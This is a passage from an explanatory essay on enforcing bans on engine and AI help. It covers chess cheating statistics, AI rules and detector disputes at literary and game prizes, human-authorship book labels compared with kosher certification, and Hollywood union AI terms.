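Suppose a player faces 100 positions (the numbers are invented). An honest player with the same rating would have a 40% chance of finding the engine's move in each of 60 difficult positions and an 80% chance in each of the 40 easier ones. The expected number of matches is 24 + 32 = 56. The variance, V, is 60 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 20.8, so one standard deviation is about 4.6 moves.

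| Moves matching the engine | z-score | Honest players who would do at least as well | Status under FIDE's 2022 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1.32 | About 1 in 11 | No evidence of cheating |
| 68 | 2.63 | About 1 in 235 | Can support other evidence |
| 79 | 5.04 | About 1 in 4.4 million | Sufficient without other evidence |

For over-the-board chess, FIDE (2022) set a threshold of 5.00 for cases with no other evidence and allowed a score of 2.50 or more to support cases that had other evidence. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a score above the official threshold creates a presumption of cheating. Another set of FIDE rules, with a threshold of 4.25, lets players rebut that presumption by showing that they probably played fairly.

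The threshold needs to be high because many people play and few of them cheat. In a tournament of 235 honest players, on average one will reach 68 matches by luck. FIDE says its threshold for online chess gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play, and it considers the over-the-board threshold similar. An honest player reaches 5.00 about once in 3.5 million times, so the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 if one player in 3,500 cheated and every cheat reached the threshold.

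The test is much weaker against a strong player who cheats sparingly. If the player in the example took three extra moves from an engine, z would rise by only about 0.66. Yet *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a little well-timed help can have a disproportionate effect on results. *Chess Signatures of Play* adds that the total does not show which positions the player got right. A search at the door is probably more useful than the statistics against an expert who needs one hint per game.

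FIDE's procedure has two stages, a screening and a full test (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). Everyone in an event can therefore go through the same screening, whether or not anyone has accused them.

### How common is cheating online?

No arbiter can search a player who is sitting at home. Chess.com, the largest online platform, relies mainly on software, and in early 2025 it analysed about 20 million games a day. It publishes the number of accounts it closes in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* and in monthly posts such as *Fair Play Update* (2025) and *Fair Play Update* (2026):

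| Period | Accounts closed for fair play violations | Closed accounts of titled players |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | About 314,000 | 34 |
| August 2025 | 123,000 | 16 |
| December 2025 | 136,000 | 11 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,000 | 18 |

The accounts Chess.com closed for cheating in January 2026 amounted to 0.52% of its active users. This figure leaves out cheats who escaped detection. It may also include some honest players, and it can count one cheat more than once because a person can open several accounts.

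Opponents' reports are only accusations, and the company's own staff make the findings that lead to closures. The site counted more than 1.2 million reports that January, about eight for every closure. According to Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March, a report almost always triggers an automatic review of the player's games. Reporting a peer is easier here than under the Satmar Rebbe's order because the suspect is usually a stranger who has just beaten the person reporting, not a relative.

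The best evidence on strong players comes from Titled Tuesday, a regular online event with prize money. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* compares players' results over a year with a statistical model's predictions. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of about 50 players for cheating in the event, just over 1% of the total. About 24 were among the 674 players who had done better than expected at least once (3.6% of that group), and about 26 were among the other 3,666 (0.7%). A check on results alone would therefore have missed about half of those caught. The other 96% of overperformers may have been honest and lucky, or may have cheated undetected.

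In September 2025 Chess.com introduced Proctor, monitoring software meant to give players at home some of the supervision they would have in a tournament hall. It is used for Titled Tuesday and other prize events. Rozovsky (2026), in *Fair Play Update*, credits Proctor and the fair play team with "clean events". Rozovsky is the company's director of fair play, so this is not an independent assessment, and some cheating may have gone undetected.

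The company has also increased the sanction. It used to handle most titled players' cases privately, but *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* announces that it will publicly mark the accounts of those who cheat in prize events. FIDE (2021) allows bans for cheating in its online competitions to extend to over-the-board play. S in the compliance condition is therefore large for a professional but small for an anonymous amateur, who loses a free account.

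### What could anyone prove about Niemann?

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later accused Niemann of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

Niemann had admitted cheating in some online games when he was 12 and 16. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, including some for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. But nobody produced direct evidence that he had cheated in the game against Carlsen, and an investigation for FIDE found no statistical evidence that he had cheated in games played in person.

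In 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but did not find him guilty of making a reckless accusation. Niemann's lawsuit against Carlsen and Chess.com was settled the same year, and Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again. Niemann's admitted cheating made the accusation more plausible, but could not prove that he had cheated in St. Louis.

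FIDE treats reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations as a separate offence. In a later case, FIDE (2026) combined two complaints that charged Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, with making such accusations, among other offences. This rule protects innocent players from campaigns against them. It could also deter someone with a reasonable suspicion from speaking publicly, so players need a private way to report it.

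### When everyone may use an engine

Correspondence chess players take days over each move, usually at home. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult chess engines, so it doesn't need to work out who used them. Some other organisers still ban engines in slow games, so the federation didn't have to allow them.

Draws became far more common as engines improved. Two players with good engines rarely make a losing mistake, and the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. One or two wins can be enough for the title. Players still choose openings and decide which lines their engines should examine more deeply. Allowing engines solved the enforcement problem, but the contest no longer measures how well people play unaided.

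The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese literary prize, permits AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries to the thirteenth contest (23%) as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, in one case apparently just to name a fictional disease. The prize probably attracts people who like working with AI, so this share is probably not typical of other contests. But entrants had little reason to hide their AI use, so the count is more informative than one from a prize that disqualifies anyone who admits it.

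### A game award and a science fiction prize

When nominations opened for the 2025 Indie Game Awards, video games developed with generative AI in any fashion were "strictly ineligible", according to ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025*. Developers also had to confirm that they had not used it at any stage. Soap Central reports that a representative of Sandfall Interactive gave this confirmation for *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*.

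The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game on 18 December 2025. Two days later the organisers took back both prizes, "officially retracting" them in a post quoted by Malay Mail (2025). Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* reports that Game of the Year then went to *Blue Prince* and Debut Game to *Sorry We're Closed*.

The organisers withdrew the prize because Sandfall had confirmed, on the day of the show, that it had used generative AI during production. Players could have spotted evidence of this about eight months earlier, when the game launched in April. The A.V. Club describes screenshots of a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated text and images, which the studio replaced soon after the launch.

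Removing the posters did not make the game eligible, because the rule covered how developers made a game as well as what they sold. Windows Central argues that rigid criteria like this will exclude more and more games as studios adopt AI to save time. That is a reason to reconsider the rule for future years, but a weak defence for a studio that had confirmed it met the rule when it entered.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) changed the rules of its Nebula Awards twice in December 2025 without accusing anyone. On 19 December, SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) defended a rule that excluded only works "wholly written" with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Voters would see on the ballot if a nominee had used one at any point, according to Gizmodo.

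Writers and fans objected, and the board changed the rule within hours. SFWA's *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025) exclude works written "either wholly or partially" by a language model. According to the text quoted in *Which trade organization is protecting its members from a real threat* (2025), anyone who used one "at any point during the writing process" must say so when accepting a nomination, and the work is then disqualified. The board apologised on 22 December, admitting that its attempt to inform voters had "made things worse" (SFWA).

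The protest shows that many members wanted a strict norm, but there is no evidence yet of how many follow it. The amended rule also gives nominees a reason to hide AI use, because a writer who admits to asking a chatbot for a synonym loses the nomination but can keep it by saying nothing, unless somebody finds out. The first version let writers admit to AI use and stay on the ballot. The new rules applied to the award year that began on 1 January 2025, including to writers who had finished their work months before the vote.

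### Three accused writers in 2026

In 2026 critics accused authors in three literary competitions of using AI. Much of the evidence came from Pangram, an AI detector whose results are only estimates.

| | Commonwealth Short Story Prize | Caine Prize for African Writing | Prix Goncourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or stated principle | Entrants confirm that the work is their own, without AI assistance | The prize added AI declarations for 2027, after the dispute | The academy exists to honour literature "by women and men" |
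| What triggered action | Public allegations in May | An article in *The Atlantic* in October | Accusations by an anonymous account on X |
| Evidence the organisers cited | Interviews, drafts, notes and time-stamped documents | Interviews, drafts and file metadata | Agreement between AI detectors, and plagiarism allegations |
| Outcome | Winners confirmed | Winner confirmed | Novel removed from the longlist |

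The Commonwealth prize had more than 7,800 entrants. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged three of the five regional winners, including Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. Farook (2026), the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that judges did not use AI checkers because sending them unpublished stories would raise problems of consent and ownership. Farook added that the prize had to work on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method of checking existed. Concerns about consent and ownership were a good reason not to scan thousands of private entries, but a weaker reason not to scan the winning stories, which were public and had already been scanned by Pangram.

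After a month's review, the foundation said it was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the stories, according to Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026). Nazir denied using AI and said he had written six or seven drafts with speech-to-text software on his phone, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*. He won the overall prize on 30 June. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners for more than a decade, decided to end partnerships in which it had no editorial control. The foundation then postponed opening the next contest until January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*.

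The Caine Prize did more to check its winner, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. According to its statement of 11 November, on its *Press* page, an independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza and the magazine that first published the story also supplied records of its development. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI.

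This supports Kundizeza's account, but it can't completely rule out AI use. File metadata can show when someone edited a document, but not whether they composed a sentence themselves or copied it from a chatbot on another device. An honest writer could hardly offer much more than drafts, witnesses and an explanation of how the story developed.

*The Atlantic* stood by its article. In a statement to NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026), it said that Pangram had rated the story almost 100% AI and the previous 25 winners 100% human. That comparison is relevant, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of human stories like these would still clear 25 in a row about 5% of the time. Larger tests give a better estimate of the error rate, but even a very low rate could not by itself prove that this writer had cheated.

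The Goncourt academy reached the opposite decision about *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, who denied using AI. It removed the book on 25 September, citing the integrity of the prize and the academy's role in promoting human writing, according to AFP's *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026). Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) quotes the academy's judgement that the novel was very probably largely the product of AI. The academy's president later defended the decision on the grounds that the detectors all agreed (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). Detectors may share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. The plagiarism allegations also make it hard to say what the academy would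 have done about AI alone.

All the accused writers were nonwhite, according to NPR. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called this racism. Kundizeza also objected to the idea that a change in style counts against an author, saying that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

Even an accurate detector would be unfair if people scanned only the writers they already suspected. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the Goncourt's next list went through Pangram. Scanning every book at least treats finalists alike, much as screening does in chess. The Caine Prize now requires a writer's consent before any scan. Its new policy bars AI translations and AI-generated text, even if a person has rewritten that text, but allows grammar and spelling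 tools, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026).

### Why the ban is easier to keep in chess

A chess tournament exists to find out which person plays better. Using an engine would produce better moves but defeat that purpose, so players share an interest in banning engines. The ribbon weavers lacked this protection because their customers wanted cheap ribbon and could buy it from Basel. Literary and game prizes fall somewhere in between, because they honour both a human achievement and a finished work that people can enjoy without knowing how its creator made it. *Expedition 33* lost two prizes but kept a record number from The Game Awards, according to GamesRadar.

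The chess ban is also narrower. Players may study with engines every day but can't consult one during a game, which usually lasts a few hours. The Indie Game Awards rule covers years of work by everyone on a team, and the Nebula rule covers the whole writing process. A ban is easier to follow when people are allowed to use the tool before and after the contest.

Being able to watch a chess game also helps officials enforce a ban. They can keep phones out of the hall, time every move, and compare the moves with an engine's choices and the player's rating. A novelist works alone for months, and there is no best next sentence or literary rating to compare the result with. Correspondence chess is also a contest between people and leaves the same record of moves, but nobody watches the player, and its international federation allows engines.

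Writing prizes could supervise entrants as they write, as tournaments supervise players, but they would then be judging what someone can write in an afternoon. A less drastic option would be to tell entrants in advance that finalists must produce dated drafts and discuss them with the judges. A determined cheat could fake the drafts, but that would take time, and saving time is much of the benefit of using a chatbot.

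## Labels certifying that a book was written by a person

A reader in a bookshop cannot ask authors for their drafts, as a prize can with its few finalists. Several writers' organisations now offer a label for books written without AI. The best known is Human Authored, which the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, launched in January 2025. The Guild relies on the author's own declaration, backed by a contract and a certification mark, and does not examine the manuscript.

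The Authors Guild would have preferred labels on AI-generated books, and has campaigned without success since 2023 for a law requiring them. Amazon asks authors whether they used AI but does not publish the answers. The Guild therefore offered honest authors a way to label their books as written by a person.

### How an author gets the mark

At first only members could use the scheme, and only for books with a single author, according to the Authors Guild's launch announcement. In March 2026 the Guild opened it to anyone whose book is published in the United States. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes the process:

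1. The author's identity has to be confirmed. The Guild checks members when they join, and non-members use an online verification company called Veriff.
2. The author enters the details of the book. Non-members pay $10 per title, while members pay nothing.
3. The author signs a licence agreement for that title, which includes a legal promise that a human wrote the text. Co-authors must each sign.
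4. The Guild issues a registration number and the logo, which can go on the cover, the copyright page and advertising for the book.
5. The book appears in a public database, where readers can look it up.

Authors may register only ten titles a year without special permission, which makes the scheme less useful to scammers who publish AI-generated books in bulk. Publishers can buy certifications in batches.

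If someone copies the logo onto an unregistered book, any reader can discover this in a minute by checking the database, and the Guild can sue for trademark infringement. An author who registers an AI-written book is also infringing the trademark, as well as breaking a contract and possibly committing consumer fraud, but readers can't detect this by checking the database because the book is listed there.

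### Which uses of AI are allowed

The American rule mainly covers the text. AI may contribute only a trivial amount of it, such as corrections to individual words by a spelling or grammar checker, and may not rewrite full sentences. Authors may use AI for the title, table of contents or index, but they may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

Planning a book with AI is harder to classify. In March 2026 the Authors Guild said that brainstorming and outlining did not disqualify a book. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called the exceptions "a little disappointing" and said they might be a concession to publishing executives. The Guild's FAQ now allows outlining and brainstorming only "at a very high level". It describes using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the mark, even if none of the AI's words appear in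 the book. It is unclear whether the Guild would treat this as a breach of the licence.

The Canadian version of the scheme has no such limit on planning. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* accepts research, brainstorming, outlining and "any other use that does not generate text". The two rules can therefore give different answers for the same book, as these invented manuscripts show:

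| Manuscript | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Historical novel: the author writes every sentence, uses a spelling checker and asks a chatbot how telegraph offices worked | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Thriller: a chatbot invents the plot and characters, and the author writes every sentence | Outside the spirit of the mark | Probably qualifies |
| Memoir: the author writes a complete draft, and a chatbot rewrites many of the sentences | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

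The memoir doesn't qualify for a label in either country, even though the author lived the life it describes, planned its structure and wrote the first draft. Many readers might consider it more human than the thriller. The Guild took its limit on AI text from the US Copyright Office, which makes the rule easier to defend in court, but copyright law was not designed to give readers the information they want about a book.

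Authors may also struggle to apply the rule to themselves. A reader commenting on an article about the scheme asked how a writer could reconstruct the history of a manuscript that had taken years. An early editor might have used AI, or a chatbot might have fixed a paragraph in the third draft. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, says that authors are liable if they register a book they know contains AI-generated text, which should protect those who made an honest mistake.

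### Who has signed up

By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Rasenberger's figures in Literary Hub. That was about a fifth of the Guild's more than 15,000 members, who were the only authors eligible until then. The figures count everyone who was willing to sign, whether or not they told the truth. Some of the books may predate chatbots, because the Guild accepts titles of any age.

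In Britain, the Society of Authors runs a scheme with the Guild. Authors sign a declaration and readers can search a database, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The scheme allows AI for "assistive purposes" such as spelling checks, brainstorming and research.

The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November 2026. Its scheme is open only to members, who number almost 3,000 according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). John Degen (2026), who launched the scheme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that close to 100 authors had registered by the next morning. That is about 3% of the membership.

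Canadian authors can register only books that they wrote alone and published in 2020 or later, since machine-written books hardly existed before then. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the union cannot advise individuals on whether a book qualifies, so authors have to decide for themselves.

There seems to be no public report of any of the three organisations revoking a certification or suing over the mark, though the Guild says it will act on misuse it finds through monitoring or reports from the public. The schemes are young and nobody routinely examines the books, so the lack of cases is poor evidence that the labels are used honestly.

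Lawsuits would also be expensive. Rasenberger expects each to cost at least six figures and wants the fees from non-members to help pay for them. A $10 fee leaves $8 after the identity check, which costs about $2. If each non-member registered one book, a $100,000 lawsuit would take 12,500 registrations to fund, two and a half times the number of titles on the register in March 2026. The Guild can afford to send a warning letter or ask Amazon to remove the book, and losing the Amazon listing could hurt an author quite badly. But the Guild would still have to find out that the author had lied.

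### Is an unchecked promise worth anything?

The publishing commentator Jane Friedman objected in March 2026 that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worried less about scammers than about ordinary professional authors who are not entirely honest about AI, or who assume that their own use is acceptable. Her hunch was that between 25% and 50% of works, particularly in nonfiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She based this on what small presses told her they were finding when they ran their authors' manuscripts through the AI detector Pangram.

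That is a guess about contracted manuscripts in general. Authors who volunteer for a Human Authored label are probably less likely to use AI than other authors, just as people who join a strict church are more likely to keep its rules. And "AI-assisted" could include uses the Guild allows. But if even a tenth of her lower figure applied to the register, 125 of its 5,000 books would be wrongly listed.

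Rasenberger replied, in a response Friedman published in full, that most authors are honest and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional label. The Authors Guild adds in its FAQ that publishers already rely on authors' warranties that their books are original, and do not verify this before signing the contract.

The Guild is right about the contracts, but an author who breaks the promise of originality is easier to catch than one who breaks a promise not to use AI. A plagiarist copies from someone who can recognise the passage, prove the copying by producing the earlier book, and sue. Nobody is in that position when a chatbot writes a paragraph. The chat history is normally on the author's own account, and the reader who bought the book has no reason to suspect anything. In the compliance condition, S is similar for plagiarism and AI use, but p is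 much lower for AI use.

Degen defends the Canadian scheme differently. He thinks critics are wrong to ask for proof, because his own declaration "is not about proof. It's about a promise" to readers. He has years of drafts of his crime novel *Seldom Seen Road*, which he registered through the British scheme, but he doesn't want to join what he calls the "prove you're human" sweepstakes. He also objects to people feeding other writers' work into AI detectors without permission, and says that much of this has targeted emerging authors of colour.

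A promise can be valuable when the reader has reason to trust the person making it. Degen's readers may know his work, and his signature puts his reputation at stake, but they would probably have believed him without a logo. Readers need more help with authors they have never heard of, and a dishonest stranger can make the same promise. Degen explains well why a writer might want to sign, but says little about why a buyer should rely on the label.

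An author gains little by lying to get a label that few buyers look for, so even a small expected penalty (p × S) could deter it. If the label began to increase sales, more people would want to fake it, and the Guild would need better enforcement.

### Checks by publishers

Books By People, an organisation that certifies books through their publishers, claims to check books rather than rely on a promise alone. According to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, a publisher first answers questions about how it uses AI and then becomes a member. For each title, the organisation reviews accounts of how the book was created, the manuscript's history, and what it calls "signature analysis". Books that pass get a mark, and readers can look them up with a QR code.

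A manuscript's history is better evidence than a signature alone, because a cheat would have to spend time inventing a plausible series of drafts. But a cheat can still retype a chatbot's sentences, which was also the weakness of the file metadata in the Caine Prize case. The organisation describes its review as short, so it may not catch someone who has prepared. It also has a reason not to reject too many books, because the publishers it assesses are its customers.

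Eighteen German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and dtv, chose a simpler version. They presented a joint label, "Von Menschen" ("by people"), at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October (Hesse, 2026, *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*). They promise that human authors write the texts, artists create the illustrations, and editors check both. They may still use AI for research and internal work, and there are apparently no plans for independent checks. But unlike the Canadian declaration, the label covers illustrations, which matter a great deal in a children's book.

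According to Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, Austrian publishers rejected a blanket "AI-free" sticker, telling the news agency APA that it was unworkable, and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use. Belgian publishers were still considering a label.

A disclosure clause lets an author who asked a chatbot to tidy up a chapter say so and keep the contract, whereas under a label scheme the same author has to give up the label or lie. The first version of the Nebula Awards rule worked similarly to a disclosure clause. But the disclosure goes to the publisher, and readers learn of it only if the publisher passes it on. It also still depends on the author's word, although an editor who has worked with the author for months is better placed to doubt it than the Guild is.

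### Could a detector do the checking?

Some companies already sell certification by software. Verify My Writing runs a text through the detector Pangram and offers a "certified human written" seal if the score is at least 95 out of 100. Rasenberger told Friedman that no detector was yet accurate enough for the Guild, but that the Guild would use one if that changed.

Early detectors were not good enough. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The best detectors have improved greatly since then. In their 2025 paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that commercial detectors beat an open-source one by a wide margin, and that Pangram made almost no errors on medium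 and long passages.

People can also be good at recognizing AI-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that five people who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote. Some of the AI-written articles had been paraphrased to avoid detection.

These studies mostly asked people or software to tell human writing from AI-generated text. The memoir in the table above would be harder to classify because it mixes the two. No detector could identify the thriller, since the author wrote every sentence in it.

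Even a good detector can produce many false accusations if few authors cheat. Let c be the share of books that break the rule, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of honest books that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged author is innocent is then

(1 − c) × f / [(1 − c) × f + c × d]

Suppose the Guild scanned 5,000 registered books with a detector that caught 90% of the rule-breakers (all the rates here are invented):

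| Books that break the rule | Honest books flagged by mistake | Rule-breakers flagged | Honest authors flagged | Chance that a flagged author is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 100 | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 2% | 1 in 100 | 90 | 49 | 35% |
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 0 or 1 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1 in 100 | 1,125 | 38 | 3% |

How likely a flag is to be correct depends on what share of the registered books are falsely labeled, which neither Friedman nor Rasenberger knows. If Friedman's hunch about nonfiction applied to the register, most flags would be correct even with a mediocre detector, but most would be wrong with the same detector if Rasenberger is right that nearly all the authors are honest.

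An error rate of 1 in 10,000, which Pangram says it achieves, would make this problem small. But the rate can be higher for some writers even when the average is low. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged for one book after another, and scanning the text again will not help. In 2023, this happened to people writing in their second language.

The Guild was probably too pessimistic about how accurate detectors had become by March 2026, but it had good reason to be careful because it would be accusing named people of breaking a contract. It could use a detector as FIDE uses its first screening in chess. If the detector flagged a book, the Guild would privately ask the author for drafts, and it would revoke the mark only if the author could not explain how the book was written. This would deter careless cheats more than determined ones, who can edit their text until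 it passes the detector.

### Do readers care who wrote the book?

Friedman also doubted that the label would sell books. When she wrote, she knew of no study showing that certification raised a book's market value, and publishers did not seem eager to certify. Her copyeditor, Nicole Klungle, who reads a lot of fiction, disagreed and said she would "absolutely value" a signal that meant more than "passed the captcha".

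Experiments suggest that people think less of a work if they believe AI made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments on visual art with 2,965 participants. Participants rated images lower when a label said AI had made them, even if they could not tell these images from human work. Seeing images labelled as AI-made also led people to rate human-made ones as more creative.

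Knowing that AI wrote a story may not change what people will pay to read it. In a 2025 study, the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. More than 650 Americans read the first half. Half knew that AI had written it, and the others were told it was by Brown. To read the ending, they had to give up some of their payment for taking part or spend time transcribing text. Those who knew about the AI judged the story more harshly but were willing to give up just as much money and time to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

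This is a reason not to rely on opinion polls. Gerke's *KI in der Literatur* reports, for example, that Germans are mostly sceptical of AI in literature, although younger readers are more open to it. But the study has limits too, because people who have read half a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. A shopper choosing between two unopened novels might give the label more weight.

A bookshop also differs from these experiments because most of its books have no label. A missing mark could mean that AI wrote the book, or that the author had never heard of the scheme. Some authors fear that readers will assume AI wrote any unmarked book. That assumption would be unreasonable, since only 5,000 titles had been registered by March 2026.

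Others think readers should ignore how a book was written. Friedman has said she would prefer to judge writers by their output, and an author who had openly used AI on a memoir quoted her with approval in Fortune (2026). Three judges for an independent publishers' award had read the memoir, including its disclosure of AI use, and given it a medal. Judging by output is reasonable for assessing prose, but it is less satisfying for readers who want to hear from another person.

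### What kosher certification has that book labels lack

Buyers of kosher food, like buyers of human-written books, cannot tell for themselves when the rules have been broken. A biscuit made with a forbidden fat can taste the same as one that follows Jewish dietary law. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton studied how the American kosher industry dealt with this problem. By then, more than 300 private certifiers served over 12 million consumers, and annual sales exceeded $12 billion.

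In the early twentieth century, the kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud, price-fixing and racketeering, and there were even murders. New York passed a law against kosher fraud in 1915, but Lytton credits the later improvement mostly to independent certification agencies, which trained inspectors and set common standards. A federal court struck down New York's law in 2002 for entangling the state with religion, but private certification continued.

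The most obvious difference is that these agencies inspect what they certify and the Authors Guild does not. A certifier reviews the ingredients and sends someone to the factory, often without warning. A factory makes the same product every day, so one visit reveals a good deal about the rest of the year. An author writes a book once, usually at home, and has finished it by the time anyone applies for a label. The nearest equivalent to a factory visit would be a random audit of drafts. If the Guild audited 5% of titles and caught half of the rule-breakers among them, p, the chance of catching a rule-breaker, would be 2.5%. A sanction that cost an author $20,000 would then have an expected cost of $500, which could well be more than the label earns them.

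Kosher agencies also depend on repeat business. A food company pays its certifier year after year, which tempts the certifier to be lenient. But an agency's symbol appears on the products of many companies, and a scandal at one makes buyers doubt the others. Keeping a dishonest client can therefore cost the agency more than losing its fee. In 2013 the Rabbinical Council of California withdrew its certification from a large kosher butcher in Los Angeles just before Passover, one of the busiest times of the year, after a private investigator filmed deliveries arriving while the inspector was away. The agency's inspection had failed, but defending the shop would have put too much of its other business at risk.

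The Guild also has a reputation to protect, but most of its income does not depend on the mark. Enforcing the mark is also awkward for the Guild, because most of the authors it would have to punish are its own members, whom it exists to defend.

Rival kosher certifiers also check one another. A biscuit containing chocolate is kosher only if the chocolate is, so the agency certifying the biscuit has a reason to find out how careful the chocolate's certifier is. It can refuse ingredients certified by an agency it considers lax. Books have no ingredients of this kind, so Verify My Writing has little reason to care whether the Guild's register is accurate.

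Without that mutual checking, competition could easily favour the most lenient label. A minority of very attentive customers partly protects kosher agencies from this. Only about 8% of the people who buy kosher food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but the strictest of them know the symbols, avoid the ones they distrust and report mistakes, which benefits all the other buyers. Book labels could one day have similar protection, since people who use chatbots a lot are good at recognising chatbot prose, and Klungle says she can already tell which novels ChatGPT wrote. For now, a reader who spots such a novel with a Human Authored logo can report it to the Guild, which would then have to prove that a chatbot wrote it.

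## Union rules on AI in Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargains over how film and television writers work, whereas the Authors Guild labels books that people have already written. The WGA and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Both unions went on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118, and AI was one of the main disputes. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, of the writers' bargaining committee, who feared that before the next negotiations in 2026 the companies might just say "we don't need you".

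The rules that came out of the strikes began as community norms. Members demanded them and gave up months of pay to get them, but they are now terms of a contract with employers, enforceable in federal court.

### What the writers won in 2023

The writers' AI terms are in Article 72 of their main contract, printed in full in the WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement. The article starts from the principle that AI is not a person and therefore cannot be a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material".

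Article 72 affects writers' pay. Writers earn more for a new screenplay than for rewriting an existing one. The first writer also has a better claim to the screen credit and to "separated rights", such as the right to publish the script. Without Article 72, a company could generate a draft with a chatbot and hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it.

Suppose a new screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000 (invented figures). If the company could hand a writer a chatbot's draft and pay only for a rewrite, it would save $60,000. Under Article 72, it must pay that writer the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for starting without assigned material. A second writer hired later to revise the first writer's version gets the rewrite rate. In the compliance condition, the clause mainly reduces G, because an AI draft no longer makes the first writer cheaper.

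The rule exempts AI material that someone has already published or exploited. A company could try to use this exception by putting a chatbot's story online and then giving it to a writer as source material. The companies promised not to publish AI material in order to evade the rule, but the Guild would have to prove that a company had published it for that purpose.

A company may not require a writer to use a program that generates script material, though it may require one that checks for plagiarism. Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. The company can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright. If it consents, the script still counts as the writer's own work, so the company cannot pay less for it.

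Companies must also disclose AI-generated material that they give to writers. The WGA's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this duty broadly to cover AI-generated notes on a script. But the disclosure clause applies when a company tells a writer to use the material as the basis for a script, and an arbitrator might not agree that notes meet that description.

Article 72 does not stop a company from generating scripts with AI. It also leaves open whether companies may train AI on writers' work, and both sides reserved their rights on that question.

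### Consent for digital replicas

The actors' main concern was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) calls a replica "employment-based" if it comes from the performer's work on a particular production, often through a scan. Producers can also use "independently created" replicas from other sources.

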